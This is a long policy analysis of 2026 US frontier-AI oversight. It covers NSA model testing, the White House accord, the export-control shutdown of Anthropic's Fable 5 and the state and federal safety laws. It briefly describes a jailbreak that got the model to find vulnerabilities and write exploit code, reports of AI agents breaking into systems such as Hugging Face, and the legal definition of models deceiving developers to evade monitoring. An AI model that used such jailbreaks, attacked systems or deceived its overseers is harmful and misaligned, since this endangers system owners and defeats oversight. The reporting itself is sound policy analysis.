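OpenAI is the clearest example of a company that has taken part. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order in June. Anthropic said that it looked forward to helping the White House carry it out, but this does not show that it has submitted a model. According to CBS News, neither the companies nor the government have to disclose who takes part, so outsiders cannot tell how many models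 the NSA has tested or designated.

CAISI, now called CAISSI, also has a role in the framework but does not lead it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. The NSA director consults both men, among other officials, so the move may give the centre's staff more say in the framework than the order does.

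### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's former xAI. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it, but NIST's May announcement named neither.

The companies promised four layers of control. The first is a set of internal measures to monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and to stop them from breaking into other systems. The second is an internal team that makes sure these measures work. The third and fourth are an outside auditor and a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts this "self-policing" with the June order,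 under which the government examines models itself.

Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This differs from the NSA's testing, because a model's score on a hacking benchmark doesn't show whether it does what its developer wants. The accord therefore covers something that the order misses, but the company hires the firm that audits it.

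That arrangement has a weakness familiar from financial auditing, where an auditor who depends on a client for fees has a reason to be lenient. Even before the accord, outside assessments of AI relied on vendors that the companies had selected, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the problem as a "giant loophole" in its title and raises the question in its standfirst of who audits the auditors. Avani Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation, but the question is still fair.

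The accord had no public timetable for two months. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

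The order of these steps is odd, because an auditor who starts work in December may have no minimum standards to check against until the end of January. Under the published milestones, a committee of each company's own board reviews whether the company has kept to the accord, and the government has no stated part in that review.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Department of War's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

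The Force is a coordinating body, and Trump defined its purpose as keeping America in the lead. It is also to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. By early November the White House had formally established the Force, and Trump had asked his council of science advisers for a separate report on risks, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Force was presumably the task force that met the accord's signatories in December.

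### Is a voluntary design good enough?

The administration's main argument is about speed, and rests on the belief that a slower America would lose to China. Section 1 of the order attributes America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and promises to work closely with industry to get the best technology to defenders quickly. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the White House presented the accord, Vice President JD Vance also praised working with AI companies over regulating them.

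A Semafor columnist makes a better case for the framework, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe because the science is too young. The practical use of the tests is therefore to give the government a head start on new capabilities, for attack as well as defence. On this view, the framework can provide useful early warning without a power to block anything. It also took only two months to set up, and Congress could hardly have passed a testing law that quickly.

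The order's benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen would never become a covered frontier model. In September, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. CAISI's agreements do cover biological and chemical risks. But those tests depend on CAISI, which has had no permanent director for months, while the NSA handles the cyber tests.

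It makes sense to involve the NSA because it knows more about advanced hacking than a standards agency does, and because attackers could learn what to aim for from a public benchmark. But if the NSA both sets and applies the threshold, no outsider can catch its mistakes, as Iris Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. However, adding an assessor would take time, and the government has at most 30 days.

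Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. A bank that does not get early access to a new model cannot find out why, and its competitor may have received the model weeks earlier. Ropes & Gray expects this tiered access to affect competition, and warns that foreign developers may be reluctant to submit models to an American intelligence agency.

The most basic criticism is that a company can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Companies have reason to hesitate because the agencies may ask about a model's architecture and training data. Federal systems would then hold sensitive details about several companies' models, which would make those systems a target for foreign hackers.

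So far, companies seem to be under pressure to take part. Ropes & Gray argues that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become expected practice, so a company that stays out may damage its reputation. Developers that want government contracts also have a reason to cooperate. Three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

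These incentives are strongest for a company that wants the government's goodwill and has time to spare, and weakest for one that is racing a competitor to release or suspects its model will do badly. Such a company can legally skip the review and does not have to tell the public.

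## What can the US government compel without a testing law?

No federal law lets the US government order a company to submit an AI model for testing, but older laws let it stop a company from supplying one. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order that invited developers to share their models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic, without using any legal power, to let US agencies test new models before Britain's AISI received them.

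### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg News, which saw the letter, reported in Business Standard that Anthropic needed a licence to send either model to any other country or to give any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and said the requirement would last until further notice.

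Export controls usually apply to goods or technology sent abroad, but American rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreigner gets access to controlled technology inside the United States. Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer in San Francisco use Fable 5, just as it would have needed one to supply the model to Canada. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A law firm's guide on Mondaq warned that a company could also inadvertently breach the controls if its internal software automatically passed a foreign employee's requests to one of the models. The guide called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

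Lutnick did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But the letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday and took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, including Americans.

Nationality is an odd basis for restricting access to a model with a flaw in its safeguards. If Anthropic had been able to identify its American users, it could have kept Fable 5 running for them without repairing the flaw, and an American criminal could have exploited it. The company's foreign engineers could not have used the model to help with the repair. Commerce probably chose an export control because that was the power available rather than because it suited the problem.

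### What was wrong with Fable 5?

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, but he cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes. The same day, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

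Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail 18 days later. Researchers at Amazon had written a report on how they got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5.

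If that is right, taking Fable 5 offline took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and its comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The comparison doesn't rule out that someone could have used the same technique on harder targets, where Fable 5's greater ability would have mattered. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models, but the government has published no evidence that would let outsiders check this claim.

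The company did not object to the government having the power to stop a release, but wanted that power to come with a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order met none of those principles. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would therefore halt new releases across the industry.

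The closest thing to a government explanation is a report, based on anonymous sources, that officials feared a China-linked group might use the jailbreak to reach Mythos. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats the report as unconfirmed, but such a fear would fit the legal basis that Lutnick cited.

Without published reasons, other explanations for the June order are hard to rule out. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump had told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Anthropic had filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. MeriTalk quoted Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that government must be able to block models in extraordinary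 situations but that such decisions need protection from "impulse and political favoritism". Nothing on the public record shows that the dispute influenced the order, but a published standard would have made it easier to check whether it did.

The timing also shows that the government's own testing had little to do with the order. Anthropic released Fable 5 after US officials, AISI and private testers had spent weeks attacking its safeguards, then had to withdraw it within three days because of a report from another company. The testers, including Anthropic's own teams, had spent thousands of hours in total, and Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak. They may well have found narrower ones. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer said that AISI had got round the safeguards before the launch, in ways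 that could reveal instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but neither confirmed nor denied what it had found.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, and Bloomberg's account mentions no other way to challenge the decision. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute for controls of this kind, exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules that let companies challenge a federal agency in court. A company can still claim that its constitutional rights have been violated.

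Anthropic negotiated instead. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on the Monday after the letter, and over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Glasswing's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government.

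Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. On the company's own evidence, then, the repair satisfied the government but made little difference to what an attacker could do.

CAISI played some part in the models' return, though it isn't clear how large. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The tests therefore probably informed the decision, but neither Anthropic nor Lutnick said that passing them was a condition. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's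 own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted. CAISI has not publicly confirmed this. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations.

Lutnick attached other conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

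Anthropic's own list went further. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It also promised staff to work with the testers and a "significant" amount of computing power for their tests. The company presented these as partly existing work and partly new proposals. An export control can't directly require a company to submit a model for testing. But losing its best product for 18 days gives a company a strong reason to offer access, and Anthropic made its offer on the day the controls ended.

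Other developers could draw the same lesson. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers because the government had asked it to. Axios called the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment" and noted that nobody had explained what Anthropic had changed to address the worry about foreign users, which was the letter's only subject.

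### Washington asks to go first

AISI tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June. On 1 September Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI for pre-release testing. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still spoke to Anthropic every day.

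On 24 September Politico reported a possible reason. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose report ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day.

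Politico described a delay in partners' access to new models, though some British coverage called it a ban. A senior US official said the government wanted to review new models and secure American systems before partners received them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official's justification that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. This arrangement may explain how AISI could still test GPT-6 Astra before release, since OpenAI had also submitted the model for American review. But later access is of little use to partners if the company releases the model as soon as the American review ends.

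It is also unclear whether the request explains the loss of Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but Bloomberg reported that the company had given AISI no explanation. In its launch post, Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible.

Neither company would have broken a promise to Britain by agreeing to the American request. Their memoranda with the British government do not guarantee AISI access to any models, and the US government is not a party to them. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, citing Politico, reports that the companies had to choose between withholding models from AISI and displeasing the White House. The June letter had shown what the consequences of displeasing it could be. The letter's wording would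 also have prevented Anthropic from giving either model to AISI's foreign staff without a licence, so Commerce could presumably have turned the September request into an order.

### What AISI got back

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he partly credited a recent gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles in Scotland.

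The only model Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, is Google's. Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example doesn't show that AISI had recovered any access it had lost. The Indian Express noted that he did not list the other models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

Firmer evidence about OpenAI came on 1 December, when AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Both completed Zero Energy, a simulated attack on the network of a company with valuable research. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the exercise and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, which suggests OpenAI was still giving AISI more access than an ordinary customer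 gets. AISI said it planned to run the test on other companies' models, but the report of its results does not mention Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Developer | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Tested before release in June |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | None at launch on 1 September; later access unconfirmed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Unconfirmed; not named by Narayan |
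| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tested before release in September |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Unconfirmed; not named by Narayan |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Narayan confirmed testing on 12 October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | AISI published results on 1 December |

When reporters asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In the Lords debate in June, Lionel Tarassenko had similarly warned that American restrictions on access would happen again, and argued that Britain should train its own model. A British model might keep hospitals and ministries running if America cut them off, but AISI would learn nothing from it about the American models that most people use.

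### Did the EU have the Mythos models?

De Zoete's account of the Mythos 5.1 launch rules out access by EU bodies as well as British ones. It doesn't establish whether the AI Office or any other EU body had used Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and AISI's early access to those models isn't evidence that EU bodies had it too. In any case, the June order would have barred EU officials from accessing Mythos 5 from 12 June until at least the end of the month, unless Anthropic obtained a licence for them.

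The European Commission, unlike AISI, can legally order a company to recall a model from the EU market. That power is little use for examining a model supplied only to American organisations. If the US government stopped a company from releasing a new model abroad, EU testers relying on the law and British testers relying on voluntary agreements might be equally short of access.

### The case for speed and secrecy

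Supporters of the June order can argue that a government which learns of a dangerous flaw in a widely available model should not wait for a hearing. Attackers can use the flaw during any notice period, and a public explanation might tell them how. One peer defended the order in the Lords on roughly these grounds, saying that the American government had acted urgently because of security flaws and had used the legislation available to it, with "no sinister or hidden agenda". He also pointed out that American companies had lost access too.

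A similar argument supports testing at home first. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in software could find them in American government networks, so American officials had good reason to want a few weeks to repair their own systems. Each additional organisation that holds the model also creates another chance of a leak. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports the request alongside several incidents in which AI systems broke into real computers. The day before Politico's story, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal in June.

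Urgency is a good argument for the first few days of the June order, but a weaker one for not giving the company written reasons. Anthropic already had the model and had to fix the flaw, so a confidential explanation would not have helped attackers and might have shortened the shutdown. Keeping the reasons from the public is easier to defend, at least until the company has fixed the flaw. But by 30 June Anthropic had published an outline of the method, and the government still had not said what standard Fable 5 had failed.

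Congress could let the government act just as quickly while leaving less to one official. A law could allow the Commerce Department to suspend a model at once, but require it to give the developer its technical reasons within days and let a judge with security clearance review them in private. Such a law would not improve AISI's place in the queue. Britain would need an agreement with Washington for that, and the one it reached in October has no published text.

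## What do US state laws require, and what would federal bills add?

Congress has not passed a law on testing frontier models, but three states have laws regulating the companies that develop them. California's has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028. All three require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan. Only Illinois also requires them to hire an outside auditor, and none gives state officials the right to test a model themselves. A bill in Congress, the American AI Security Act, would give the NSA that right.

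### Developers write their own safety plans

New York and Illinois largely follow California's SB 53. *California SB 53* (2025), the law's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes any later fine-tuning, so further training can bring an existing model under the law.

The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue would be exempt from these duties, however capable its model. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

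A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

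With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It could comply by stating that none were. The law doesn't prescribe any tests, and the company sets its own thresholds for unacceptable risk.

SB 53 nonetheless makes these plans enforceable. Several developers already had safety frameworks but could ignore them without paying a fine. Now a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. But this gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also weaken a framework later if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

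In its framework, the developer also sets out how it decides when a modified model differs enough from the previous version to need a new report. AISI's results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that this decision could matter a great deal, because a company that treated the stronger checkpoint as a minor update might publish nothing about it.

Under the law, giving a model to outside users counts as deployment unless they get it mainly for development or evaluation. A limited release to banks would therefore normally require a public report, but giving the same model to CAISI for testing would not. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which can include models that never go on sale. These summaries are normally due every three months.

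### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act uses California's thresholds but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each risk. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication, so New York could ask companies for more information without passing another law.

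From 2027, New York and Illinois will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
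| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
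| State's own tests | No right to test | No right to test | No right to test |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

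### Which incidents must companies report?

All three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a material increase in catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke deception.

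This is a high threshold. An AI agent could probably steal a hospital's patient records without triggering a report if nobody was hurt, the risk fell well short of a catastrophe, and the agent had not deceived its developer. The California amendments narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm, so the law does not cover most near misses.

The deadlines also differ. If a developer obtains good evidence on 1 March 2027 that an incident has occurred, it must tell New York and Illinois by 4 March and California by 16 March. All three states require developers to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

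Officials may also hear from a company's staff. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Staff reports are a useful check on a system that relies on companies to describe their own work, but they depend on employees being willing to speak up.

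### What an Illinois auditor may see

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law's main innovation as independent verification, rather than relying only on documents developers write about themselves.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the duty applies. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor still has an incentive to be lenient, a problem that also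 affects the White House accord.

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can forbid the auditor to take notes or to copy or remove documents. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could make it harder for an auditor to check a complicated claim or defend a critical finding later.

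The audit covers whether the developer has complied with its duties on frameworks, reports and truthful statements. Suppose a company commits in its framework to running each biology test ten times. The auditor can check whether the company did so, but doesn't have to judge whether ten runs are enough or whether the test is any good. The Act doesn't mention access to the model. An auditor might argue that it needs to use the model to check some claims, but the Act's wording gives the auditor only a weak basis for demanding this.

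The auditor then writes a report that says whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. The state also receives the redacted version. The company may remove trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must generally explain the redactions. The audit provisions give officials no right to demand an unredacted report. However, legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, because the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests.

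A critical audit report wouldn't stop a company from releasing a model. The Attorney General would have to sue over a breach, and a court could impose a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation. The audit's main value is that someone outside the company would compare its public claims with its internal records, which neither California nor New York requires.

### California's rules for auditors

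On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about who does this checking. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations, which can test frontier models, by 1 January 2028. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, gives the 2028 date, which is also when Illinois's audit duty begins. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

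These laws work differently from SB 53. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* summarises SB 813 as rules for selecting and regulating the organisations that assess AI risks. Such rules don't in themselves require developers to use those organisations. A developer could choose a California-certified organisation for its Illinois audit, but Illinois requires only demonstrated competence, not a certificate.

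Outside evaluators may need a lot from the companies they evaluate, and certification could help with this problem. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. An article from McNerney's office reports that the work used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR also relied on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong. Certification could set standards for such arrangements, but someone would still have to pay for the computing.

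Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again before they deploy a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. MeriTalk reports that the reviews would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

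The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Department of War, the NSA and other officials. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension. A company could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government did not finish the process on time, the company could release the model anyway.

This would go well beyond the voluntary, cyber-only scheme in Executive Order 14409 and would also cover later changes to a model. For example, if the NSA had reviewed GPT-6 Astra under such a law and found the unsanctioned attacks that AISI reported after the model's release, it could have recommended a fix for OpenAI to make before releasing the model.

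The rule on missed deadlines would protect companies from an agency that never replies. But the law would only work if the NSA had enough staff and computing power. Several companies could submit models in the same month, and each substantial modification would need another review. An overstretched agency might miss a deadline and let a dangerous model through.

### The Great American AI Act and the dispute over state laws

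In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other House members, two from each party, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, with the same $500 million revenue threshold as the state laws and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. According to an explanatory document from Trahan's office, it would also set federal standards for audits and whistleblower protection.

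The draft would therefore apply something like the Illinois model nationwide, while the American AI Security Act would bring in government testers. Its penalties of up to $1 million a day would be much heavier than the states'. A 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million, whereas California caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million.

In exchange, the draft would bar states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how models are used and deployed. This is federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting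 it. If Congress passed the draft in spring 2027, Illinois's own audits would probably not begin before the bar expired in 2030.

Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in every state. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an "emerging patchwork". But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same three laws a "de facto national compliance standard", because they are so similar and developers operate nationwide.

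For now, the main duties in the three states appear compatible. A developer can meet the strictest version of them by reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring a suitable auditor. It would still have to file separate paperwork, and might face separate penalties for the same failure. The argument that state laws form a conflicting patchwork is stronger as a warning about the future, because other states could pass laws that conflict.

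Opponents doubt that Congress would keep up with the technology. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said it did not protect people enough to justify overriding the states.

Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, which would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Trahan seems to have moved towards the critics. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The revision would answer Carson's objection, but it would take away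 much of what companies hoped to gain from preemption, because states could still set stricter rules.

### Congress after the November elections

None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. The American AI Security Act was with two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence. It is very unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in early January.

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes there. They would then need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override his veto (290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes).

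Trump has favoured voluntary testing, so he may well oppose a bill that ties release to the NSA's recommendations. Still, the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and more than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

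The new majority also has several competing plans. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal agency to protect the public from its risks. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a single House panel on AI to keep their own jurisdictions, which could make it harder to combine the plans.

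States may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the same elections, and any of them could copy Illinois.

### Should government review be mandatory?

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, because outside evaluators can help developers but don't have the capacity or the security clearances to do the government's job. He is right that clearances matter, because an auditor without one cannot compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons and so may not recognise the most dangerous answers. Mandatory review would also cover the companies most likely to skip a voluntary test.

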